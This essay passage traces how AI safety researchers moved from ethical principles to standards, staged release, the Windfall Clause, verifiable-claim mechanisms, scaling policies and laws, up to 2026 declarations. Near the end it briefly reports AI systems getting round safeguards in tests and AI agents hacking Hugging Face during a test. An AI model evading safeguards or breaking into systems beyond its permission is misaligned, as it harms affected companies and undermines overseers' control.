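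He also found that the leading laboratories that shared his concerns were "conspicuously absent" from the standards committees. OpenAI's Charter mentioned sharing standards research, but only at a later time, when the company would publish less. The Partnership on AI worked on best practices instead of formal standards.

Standards could also do harm by making AI systems easier to build and sell across borders, which might speed up a race. Cihon replied that the committees would have this effect whether or not safety researchers joined them, and that researchers who took part could at least add safety requirements and help rivals trust one another. He cited the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a loose framework that led to the enforceable Montreal Protocol. That precedent supports principles about as well as it supports standards, because the Vienna Convention was itself a vague agreement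 that became useful later. Cihon did not dismiss principles either, and opened a July 2019 article, *AI & Global Governance*, with the OECD's new principles before making his case for standards.

The standards committees were slow to take up the subjects Cihon cared about. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still described their work as mainly about market efficiency and ethical concerns, though it was quoting Cihon's report from five years earlier.

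### GPT-2 and the rules of publication

OpenAI tried a different kind of rule on itself by releasing a model in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that the company feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse. The delay gave OpenAI time to study each version before releasing the next, and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

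Other developers could see what OpenAI had done and choose whether to copy it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in steps. The company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and, after talking to other researchers, decided not to publish his version. Students at Brown University built a similar model and published it, partly to show that it could be done.

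Once a replica was public, withholding the original protected very little. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy could not work for long because motivated people could reproduce the results. A publication norm therefore has to cover everyone who can build the model. Attendees at a dinner the Partnership on AI held after the GPT-2 decision reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse. Its staff watched public forums, where a few people discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding, and such talk had declined by mid-May. This is weak evidence about whether the staged release worked. The model may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone undetected. OpenAI could not track skilled, state-backed groups, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

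OpenAI also signed agreements that gave outside researchers early access. Cornell University studied how easily AI-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. OpenAI published a template of the contract for others to reuse, but it still chose the researchers itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that auditors might fear losing access if they shared unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them. Staged release also depends on good security. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model leaked 12 days later.

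### Private regulators with public targets

Both standards and staged release relied heavily on developers' goodwill. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) called self-regulation and guidelines such as the IEEE's "laudable efforts" but thought they left most of the power with companies that had a conflict of interest. Gillian Hadfield was a law professor at the University of Toronto who, like Clark, worked with OpenAI.

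They doubted that governments could regulate AI alone, because governments were too slow and had too little money and expertise. The US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion on all of science in 2017, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. They proposed making regulation a business that could attract investors and engineers.

In their scheme, a government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators. Every carmaker must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which one and can switch. One regulator might demand access to driving data and use machine learning to spot risky behaviour, while another might find a cheaper method. The government checks whether the cars under each regulator meet the target, and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence if they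 do not. Officials would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

A regulator may go easy on the companies that pay it. Clark and Hadfield examined how private credit rating agencies had failed before the 2008 financial crisis, and relied on the threat of regulators losing their licences to prevent a repeat. They also warned that the market would not work if only two or three companies were developing a particular type of AI, since each regulator needs several customers and must risk losing them to a rival. Only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, so the scheme is poorly suited to the safety community's main worry. It also needs an outcome that officials can measure, such as the number of car crashes. Officials cannot wait for catastrophes to happen before measuring them, which is the problem Rohin Shah had raised about any rule for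 superintelligence.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) restated the idea and added the argument that private regulators would learn about risks from people working in the industry, and so look beyond the few harms that dominate political debate.

### A contract to share extreme profits

The Asilomar principles call for shared prosperity without specifying who will pay for it. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) observed that principles and codes had multiplied, but few people had suggested ways to turn them into legal commitments. They proposed that AI companies sign a contract to donate a large share of any profits too big to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI.

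The amount owed would work like income tax, with rates that rise as profits grow relative to the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world's output is $268 trillion:

| Profits as a share of world output | Profit in this band | Rate | Owed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
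| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The company would owe almost a tenth of its profit each year, but the expected cost of signing would be far lower. O'Keefe and colleagues put it at $649 million in 2019, assuming a 1% chance of such profits and an annual discount rate of about 10%. That was about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The estimate is sensitive to the discount rate, and a rate of exactly 10% raises it to about $1 billion.

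Allan Dafoe, one of the co-authors, had supported early principles by arguing that people will promise more while they do not know who will win. The contract applies this argument and adds a formula and a court that can enforce the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues thought American company law would allow the promise, because judges assess a donation by its expected cost when managers approve it. They compared it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later earned him more than $5 billion.

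One objection is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that a tax might be better overall, but argued that a contract needs only a willing company, not a political majority, and can send money abroad. They had a weaker answer to the objection that a company would find loopholes, which was to rely on careful drafting.

The clause might also make AI development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds it to a mathematical model of an AI race in which teams can neglect safety to go faster. If every team has promised away part of the winnings, the prize is smaller and teams have less reason to neglect safety. *Democratising AI* (2023) still described the clause as a proposal. OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns was a related idea, and its removal showed that a legal commitment can also end if the parties agree to change it.

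### "To move beyond principles"

In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) made the most explicit case for shifting the focus away from principles. Its 59 authors came from OpenAI, Google, Cambridge, Oxford, the Partnership on AI and about two dozen other institutions. Miles Brundage, by then at OpenAI, was one of the five lead authors. The other authors included Hadfield, Clark, Dafoe, Flynn, Charlotte Stix and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. According to a note in the paper, authors other than the five leads did not necessarily endorse everything in it.

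The project grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco on trust in AI development. The lead authors acknowledged that fewer than a third of the participants were women, and that people of colour and people from low-income communities were under-represented. As reviewers commented on the drafts, the lead authors narrowed the subject from trust in general to claims that outsiders can check.

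Brundage and colleagues argued that principles were insufficient because they do not bind anyone, their requirements are often unclear, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer is following them. They concluded that the field needed "to move beyond principles to a focus on mechanisms for demonstrating responsible behavior". They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can find evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true.

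Users could check promises about privacy, regulators could trace the cause of a self-driving car's accident, academics could study large AI systems independently, and developers could check that their competitors were not cutting corners on safety. This last check would fill the gap that the Asilomar principle on races had left.

The ten recommendations were:

| Type | Mechanism | Recommendation |
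| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions | Third-party audits | A coalition should set up a task force on how to run and fund them |
| | Red teaming | Developers should run exercises in attacking their own systems and share methods |
| | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try paying outsiders who find flaws |
| | Incident sharing | Developers should share more about cases where AI did or could do harm |
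| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should write logging requirements for safety-critical systems |
| | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how models reach their results |
| | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should build and share tools, and test them against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips |
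| | Measuring computing power | At least one laboratory should account for a single project in great detail |
| | Computing power for academics | Governments should fund much more of it |

Several mechanisms depend on one another. For example, an auditor who knows how much computing power a laboratory owns, and how much its declared projects used, can ask what the laboratory did with the rest. But nobody had yet developed auditing methods for AI, and audits also need funding, so the recommendation on audits is only to create a task force.

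Each recommendation specifies who should act, which many of the Asilomar principles do not. But none sets a deadline, so a laboratory could endorse them all and delay acting on all of them. Wording such as "should share more information" is also hard to violate. The recommendations form a research and development programme for making other promises enforceable, but they are about as binding as the principles.

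### From "your data is private" to a claim that can fail

Brundage and colleagues use the promise that "user data is kept private" as an example. Outsiders cannot test it because it does not specify what the company is protecting or from whom. An employee might read the raw data, a hacker might steal it, or somebody might extract it from the finished model, which can memorise parts of its training data.

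The next step is to replace "private" with something measurable. One candidate is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person. Brundage and colleagues illustrate it with a survey. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

Someone whose honest answer is "yes" will therefore say "yes" three-quarters of the time, and someone whose honest answer is "no" will say it one-quarter of the time, so a "yes" doesn't prove what any individual's honest answer is. The researchers can still estimate the total. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people would honestly answer "yes". About 150 of them and 200 of the other 800 will say "yes", for a total of about 350. The researchers know that about 250 people would say "yes" if everyone's honest answer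 were "no", so they subtract 250 and double the remaining 100 to get 200.

The strength of the protection is a number called the privacy budget, written ε. If two sets of data differ only in one person's information, then for every possible result

probability with one set ≤ e^ε × probability with the other.

In the survey, changing one person's honest answer changes the probability of a "yes" by a factor of at most three, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε means more noise and better protection.

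A phone keyboard maker could then replace "your data is private" with a claim such as "we trained this model without collecting your messages, and with a privacy budget of no more than 2 per user". Federated learning avoids collecting messages by training the model on people's own phones and sending back only updates to the model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend organising the proof with a framework called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which engineers use in the nuclear and aviation industries. The claim here is that the model stays within its privacy budget of 2. The argument is a mathematical proof that training with a certain amount of noise for a certain number of rounds stays within that budget. The evidence has to show that the company trained the model this way. An auditor could read the training code, check logs showing that this code produced the model on people's phones, and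 try to extract personal data from the model. Secure hardware could also produce a cryptographic record of which software had run. If the code added too little noise, the auditor could prove the claim false.

A checkable claim still has limits. Most users could not perform this check, so they would have to trust the auditor. They might also think that "private" means nobody can learn anything about them, which differential privacy does not promise. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who never took part. The company also chooses its own privacy budget, ε. With ε at 10, the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing, but the company could still truthfully advertise differential privacy.

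Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, but that people usually care more about the broad ones, such as whether a system is safe. They added that people may not check a claim even when they can, and that those harmed by a false claim may lack the power to do anything about it. They concluded that regulation would also be necessary.

### What the case against principles rested on

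Brundage and colleagues cited Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine, Whittlestone's paper on tensions, and the survey by Jobin and colleagues to support the claim that principles are vague and limited. They also cited a news article in *Nature* on accusations of ethics washing, and opinion surveys on the public's distrust of AI companies, to support the claim that people doubt the principles.

The evidence that the principles failed in practice is weaker. Brundage and colleagues wrote that developers had built AI systems in ways inconsistent with their stated values, but gave no example or source in that sentence. When they described "mounting skepticism" about whether anyone could enforce such commitments, they cited only an article about the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner that crashed twice because of faulty software. In these passages they cited no study measuring whether principles changed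 what companies did. The McNamara experiment on the ACM code was already available, but it tested individual developers, not companies.

They also assumed that checkable claims would work better, mostly by analogy with aviation, finance and computer security. The analogies are reasonable. Software companies, for example, had paid outsiders many millions of dollars for finding security flaws. But Boeing is an awkward example for the aviation analogy, because aviation already had audits, certification and flight recorders. Brundage and colleagues admitted in a footnote that these systems are imperfect.

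The researchers called principles a first step and did not want developers to abandon them. They valued principles because a company that publishes a code has conceded that outsiders may judge it by that code. Google's staff had used the company's principles to judge it.

### The attempt to repair principles

Charlotte Stix, one of the 59, tried to improve principles instead. She submitted *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) to a journal two months after the joint report came out. In it, she accepted that few policies could be traced to a set of principles, but suggested this might be because most of the texts were less than two years old. She also thought principles might be the only tool governments had ready in a crisis.

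She took the European Commission's expert group as her model and attributed much of its influence on EU policy to its procedure. The group asked for comments on its draft and again after publication, when it tested its checklist in 50 day-long interviews with companies and two surveys. It also listed methods for meeting each requirement, from software testing to certification.

Stix recommended that future groups begin by surveying the technology, the law and public understanding, consult widely while writing, and attach tools for putting the principles into practice. The survey can make a principle more specific. For example, a group that wants AI not to manipulate people might discover that a Californian law already requires some online bots to identify themselves but doesn't cover all AI-generated content. She also described a New York City task force on automated decisions whose recommendations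 were weak, partly because it lacked the resources to find out which systems the city was using.

Stix's advice is sensible, but one successful case is weak evidence that the procedure caused the success. The Commission had requested the guidelines and was already moving towards regulation, so it might also have used a list drawn up with less consultation. Consultation also did not preserve the group's red lines. Stix mentioned the criticism of industry's influence and proposed that the Commission hand-pick more members from civil society, which might have changed the group's balance.

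Most of Stix's colleagues in the safety community concentrated on audits, standards and laws. She soon moved on to a larger subject with *Foundations for the Future* (2021), which is about building new institutions to govern AI.

### Money and jobs

The researchers' stated reasons may not be the whole explanation, because their funding and employers also changed in these years. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, published its first general account of its AI governance grants, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. The account opens with the collapse of the Soviet Union, when two American foundations paid for a task force that wrote an influential report on keeping nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands. A funder that admires this model will probably favour detailed research that officials can use over another public statement of values. But Open Philanthropy's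 definition of AI governance also included norms, so its priorities did not rule out principles.

The account also said that few people working on AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on AI powerful enough to transform society, which gave the funder a reason to train more people who did. Open Philanthropy supported the Centre for the Governance of AI in May 2020 and later gave it $2,537,600 over two years for research and for developing new researchers. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another funder concerned with catastrophe, had paid for Cihon's report. A growing field with salaried specialists would probably have produced more technical proposals even if everyone had been satisfied with the principles.

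Some researchers also changed jobs. Brundage had left the Future of Humanity Institute for OpenAI, and Cullen O'Keefe, lead author of the Windfall Clause, had followed by April 2020. Flynn had moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank founded in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. Someone inside a laboratory can arrange a red-team exercise or a staged release, and someone in Washington needs proposals that officials can act on, so neither gains much from writing another list of values.

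Where researchers worked may also have affected which mechanisms they proposed. Five of the ten recommendations in Brundage and colleagues are voluntary actions by AI developers, and Clark and Hadfield suggested that OpenAI's own safety and policy staff could found a company to sell regulation. But Brundage had already suggested inspections and safety monitoring while he was at Oxford, before he worked at an AI laboratory.

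The shift also involved fewer people than the long author lists suggest. Four of the six people who wrote the Windfall Clause reappeared among the 59, as did six of the 15 who wrote OpenAI's account of GPT-2. Cihon thanked four of his five future co-authors on the Windfall Clause for comments on his standards report. When so few people change their views or their employers, the published record can make it look as if the whole community has changed its position.

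## Was the move away from principles a lesson learned or a change of fashion?

In 2017 several AI safety researchers thought well of principles, but by April 2020 some of them wanted to move beyond principles. Four explanations could account for the change. They can overlap, but each would have left different evidence.

One explanation is that researchers learned from seeing principles fail and chose their next tools to correct the failure. If so, the evidence of failure should be older than the new proposals, the proposals should refer to it, and the researchers should not have returned to the same kind of promise later. Another explanation is fashion, in which attention moves without evidence, as when people take up whatever their senior colleagues are discussing. In that case, hardly anyone would have checked how the principles turned out.

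A kinder explanation is that principles had done their job by giving people shared goals and a common vocabulary, and the next step was to work out the details. If so, researchers should have described principles as an early stage before they moved on from them, and later rules should reuse the principles' content. Finally, the move may have come from changed circumstances. Stronger models, new staff and more money could have made other approaches possible or urgent, whatever anyone thought of principles. In that case, the move should closely follow those changes.

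### What researchers knew when they moved

The table compares the dates of the main critiques and failures with those of the alternatives that safety researchers were working on.

| Date | Critique or failure | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November–December 2018 | McNamara's experiment on the ACM code; Wagner's charge that ethics was replacing law | |
| January–February 2019 | Whittlestone's paper on tensions; Hagendorff's survey | OpenAI starts the staged release of GPT-2 |
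| April 2019 | Google dissolves its external council | Cihon's report on standards; the workshop behind the ten mechanisms |
| September–November 2019 | Jobin's survey; Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine | |
| December 2019 | | The Windfall Clause |
| April 2020 | | Ten mechanisms for verifiable claims |
| February 2025 | Google deletes its list of barred applications | |
| April 2026 | OpenAI publishes principles without its promise to assist a rival | |

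Critiques of principles and alternatives to them appeared at almost the same time. Cihon's report and the San Francisco workshop date from the month Google's council collapsed, so work on both must have begun earlier. Mittelstadt's article came out seven months later. The only direct experiment is among the oldest items, yet Brundage and colleagues did not base their case against principles on it. The clearest failures, at Google and OpenAI, came five and six years after the move away from principles, so they cannot have caused it.

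But researchers can learn from an argument as well as from a failure, just as an engineer can reject a bridge design with no supports before anyone drives over it. By April 2020 several authors had explained that outsiders could not check whether a developer was following its principles, and the ten mechanisms were designed to address that defect. This is the best argument that the move was a lesson learned, and it doesn't depend on any company having broken a promise. It was also the only kind of learning possible so early, since most of the texts were less than two years old.

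But in 2017, before any of the critiques in the table, Brundage pointed out the gap between the Asilomar principles and action. The critiques probably gave him better support for a view he already held.

### A step that people had planned

Brundage's early doubts suggest that the move away from principles was more the next step in unfinished work than a lesson learned. He and Dafoe had both described principles or norms as a beginning while the number of published sets of principles was still growing.

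The people also stayed largely the same. Yoshua Bengio signed the Asilomar principles, and the Future of Life Institute quoted him as supporting the one on shared prosperity because people are more likely to misuse AI in violent and unequal societies. Three years later he co-wrote the mechanisms report with 58 others, including Brundage, Dafoe and Flynn. Avin and Belfield, two of the report's lead authors, had recommended red teaming to the European Commission's expert group in a comment on its draft principles. About a year later they recommended it again, this time as a way of moving beyond principles.

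So newcomers did not push out the people who had written principles. None of these people appears to have written that supporting principles had been a mistake. The closest thing to a public change of mind is the "No longer endorsed" label on Flynn's 2017 post, but that post argued against rushing into detailed policy, not for principles as such.

Belfield's comments on the mechanisms report are consistent with both explanations. In CSER's *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, he spoke of "a crisis of trust in AI development", which implies that something had gone wrong. He also said that almost all developers wanted to act responsibly but had not known what concrete steps they could take. If so, principles had settled the goals, and developers lacked only the methods. Google's later conduct fits this explanation poorly, because the company already knew how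 to turn down a weapons contract when it deleted its promise to do so.

If the principles had served their purpose, later rules should also have reused their content. Some did. The EU drew on its expert group's list, and several legislatures copied the OECD's definition of AI. The evidence from California is much weaker, although its legislature endorsed the Asilomar list in 2018. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and legislators drew on their report, rather than the Asilomar list, for SB 53, the binding law of 2025.

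The strongest evidence against the idea that the principles had done their work is the 2023 pause letter, in which Asilomar's own organisers complained that the planning the principles called for was not happening.

### An evaluation nobody wrote

The AI safety community appears never to have published an evaluation of what the Asilomar principles changed. The Future of Life Institute describes them as among the most influential sets of governance principles but gives no example of their influence. In 2018 the institute called them the most widely adopted effort of their kind, but by adoption it meant endorsement. The most detailed critique of the list, by Blue and Hogan, came from academics outside the community and dealt mainly with who had taken part. The closest thing to an evaluation from within the community is the institute's one-sentence complaint in the 2023 letter.

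The institute could easily have started an evaluation in 2019 by asking attendees and signatories whether their laboratories had changed a procedure, turned down a project or cooperated with a competitor because of the list. The answers would have been imperfect, but they would have given researchers who were about to recommend other measures a basis for comparison.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from the research organisation FAR.AI, shows how little principles figured in the community's view of its own past. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked 17 experts, among other things, what big mistakes the community had made. Nine said it had relied too much on abstract argument, and eight said the field was too insular. Neither relying on principles nor abandoning them was a main theme, although two of the 17, Gillian Hadfield and David Krueger, had been among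 the 59 authors in 2020.

Four of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* also thought people in the field deferred too much to a few leaders. One of them, Daniel Filan, described newcomers looking for the "community-approved way of doing this or that". Together with the missing evaluation, this is the strongest evidence that the move was a change of fashion, because people who defer can drop an approach as easily as they adopted it. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI, and the interviewer did not claim it was representative.

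The same interviews also suggest a more mundane reason for the silence. Three of the experts said the community had underestimated public support and policy. For a long time, most people in it had considered governance a dead end and had hoped to solve the technical problems themselves. Most safety researchers therefore had no work on principles to give up. A few dozen people did move away from principles, and their views are fairly well documented. Those views count against the fashion explanation, because people following fashion would have praised principles without reservation in 2017, when Brundage and Flynn were already pointing out what the principles lacked.

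### Whether the later levers were better

If researchers learned from the weakness of principles, the measures they later supported should have included what the principles lacked: a specific duty, checks by outsiders, and consequences for a breach. The next wave began in July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Scaling policies followed that September. In a scaling policy, a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities as they grow and to have stronger safeguards ready before it goes further. The wave also included compute thresholds, which are rules that cover any model trained with more than a set number of calculations, and state laws, which came last.

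| Lever | Specific duty | Outside checking | Cost of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principles | June 2018: Google rules out four kinds of application | April 2019: Google dissolves its council after nine days | February 2025: Google deletes the list and gets bad press |
| Voluntary commitments | July 2023: seven companies promise security tests before release | August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to tests by a US government institute | July 2023: the White House sets no penalty |
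| Scaling policies | September 2023: Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind | May 2025: Anthropic decides for itself that a new model needs stricter safeguards | February 2026: Anthropic drops its unilateral pause commitments without a penalty |
| Compute thresholds | October 2023: a US order requires reports on models above 10^26 operations | August 2026: the European Commission can test the largest models | August 2026: the EU can fine their developers up to 3% of turnover |
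| California and New York laws | January 2026: California requires published safety frameworks | January 2027: New York will require incident reports within 72 hours | September 2025: California sets fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The duties did become more specific. A developer can argue about whether its system is fair, but it can work out in advance how many calculations a training run will need. That number is only a stand-in for danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computing power.

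Outside checking has improved least. Under the California and New York laws, companies report their own incidents, so the states depend heavily on what the companies notice and admit. California also takes reports from the public and protects some whistleblowers, but neither measure involves inspecting the companies. Illinois went further this year and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

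Only laws brought penalties, and these are not always large. The state duties fall mainly on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of their revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would cost the same company $15 million or more. Laws also don't always last longer than promises. President Biden's order was binding, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, two weeks before Google deleted its list. Trump could do this alone, whereas repealing a statute takes a legislative majority.

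Scaling policies are the strongest evidence against the explanation that the community learned a lesson. Brundage and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that outsiders must be able to check developers' claims and that regulation would also be necessary. Three years later, much of the community put its hopes in documents that companies wrote, interpreted and could amend themselves. Some people objected at the time. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, criticised the company Conjecture for opposing proposals he considered sensible, such as responsible scaling policies, on the grounds that they did not go far enough. Conjecture's chief executive was Connor Leahy, the former student who had withheld his copy of GPT-2.

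Two years after the last of those interviews, Anthropic dropped the central promise of the best-known scaling policy, which was never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *DoW vs. Anthropic*, the company replaced this in February 2026 with looser commitments to transparency, risk reports and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps". The institute, which campaigns for regulation, called the change "not a reassuring move". The institute is right that the duty became weaker. But outsiders can examine a published risk report, unlike a private judgement that safeguards were adequate, so the new policy may improve outside scrutiny.

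In the same week, Anthropic kept a different promise. The Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Pentagon, demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to let the models control weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. It stood to lose a contract worth $200 million, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The campaign group PauseAI concluded in *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* that "voluntary commitments are worthless". That goes too far, since PauseAI itself complained that the Pentagon might punish Anthropic for maintaining its red lines.

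A company can keep a promise about customers by declining a sale, and everyone can see whether it has done so. Anthropic's training pledge would have required it to stop its main work while competitors carried on, and to give a guarantee that nobody yet knows how to give. Without a law, a specific promise is much more likely to survive when keeping it means losing one customer than when it means falling behind competitors.

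### How the Future of Life Institute changed its approach

Changed circumstances explain little of the move away from principles in 2019 and 2020. GPT-2 gave OpenAI a model to withhold, and several researchers had taken jobs at labs or in Washington. But audits, bounties and incident sharing would have been just as useful for the systems of 2017, and Open Philanthropy's May 2020 support for the Centre for the Governance of AI came a month after the mechanisms report.

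Changed circumstances explain much more about what happened after ChatGPT, and the best example is the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind Asilomar. The physicist Max Tegmark, who led the institute, told the news site Semafor that AI had progressed much faster than many people expected (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). In the pause letter, the institute still addressed laboratories first and asked governments to impose a moratorium only if the companies did not act quickly. It also still relied on principles. A footnote cited the OECD's text as "ample legal precedent" for requiring safe systems, although that text is not binding. Elsewhere the institute quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might be important "at some point" and answered, "That point is now."

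No laboratory paused. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and in October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter on three specific American policies, including licensing. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. That statement has 134,015 signatures, more than 23 times as many as the Asilomar principles. It also reverses the burden of proof, since the last Asilomar principle allows people to build superintelligence if it serves everybody, whereas the 2025 statement allows nobody to build it until scientists and the public are convinced.

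Tegmark stated the new approach most clearly in response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), he praised Anthropic and OpenAI for standing up for human control of lethal weapons and against domestic mass surveillance. But he said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to put these red lines into law even though Anthropic had just kept its word under heavy pressure. That was sensible, because the Pentagon could simply find another supplier, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours.

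Anthony Aguirre, who had submitted the Asilomar principles to a Vermont committee in 2021, was asking for much more by September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called on every country to do four things:

- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that their systems were safe and controllable before development and again before release
- make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives when it is significant
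- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement
- shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the market

The Asilomar list had allowed recursive self-improvement under "strict safety and control measures" and asked for verifiable safety only where feasible. A country can also punish a breach by excluding the offender from its market, even if no leading laboratory is based there. Developers may be unable to give the guarantee demanded, as Anthropic's experience with its own pledge suggests, and licensing would then amount to a ban.

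Aguirre's reason was that the companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, and he pointed to almost daily incidents. The institute had learned from the companies' conduct, not from any study of principles. It has not disowned its earlier work, and its account of the Asilomar conference still describes the principles as a guide to its work on AI. Changed circumstances and learning together explain its move to law in 2023. What the smaller group around Brundage and Dafoe did three years earlier is better explained by the completion of the work on principles, along with the influence of the critics' arguments.

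As the demands became more specific, agreement on them shrank. Tegmark has written that self-described members of the safety community are increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, quoted him with dismay and put most of effective altruism, the charitable movement that has supplied much of the field's money and staff, in the racing camp. In 2017 both camps could have supported a principle against cutting corners in a race. They now disagree over whether to race at all, a question the Asilomar text did not raise.

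### Principles return

The institute also went back to writing principles in March 2026, when it helped to organise the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its 34 principles include keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) listed the conservative activist Steve Bannon, progressives, trade unions and religious groups among the declaration's backers. Asilomar was meant to find out what AI researchers agreed on, while the declaration was meant to show politicians that voters who agree on little else agree on these principles. The institute also started a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation, so the declaration was part of a lobbying effort.

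Governments and public figures had also begun to look for shared principles again. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel prize winners and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI. The organisers set a deadline of the end of 2026 in the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), the signatories wanted the red lines to build upon and enforce existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, which would turn the earlier promises into binding rules.

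Governments first responded with another declaration. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited recent cases of AI systems getting round the safeguards in tests. They proposed mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. In November governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026, citing an AFP dispatch).

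On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

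The first and last guardrails could have come from the Asilomar list. Those on reporting and independent checks are closer to the 2020 mechanisms, so a decade of argument has influenced what politicians ask for. Britain also has a government body with experience of testing advanced models, which no country had in 2017. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. But the announcement includes no penalty for a developer that ignores the guardrails.

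Changed circumstances explain the timing of the return to principles better than fashion does, although the same idea has come round again after nine years. The people are mostly different, since researchers and technology executives settled the Asilomar list and governments are behind the latest texts. That only partly answers the case for fashion, because G20 leaders had already welcomed a set of AI principles in 2019. But Aguirre recalled that during an OpenAI test that summer AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the world's open models. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI, called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all". And because the American president opposed any binding scheme, a declaration was about as much as the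 other countries could get US-based companies to join.

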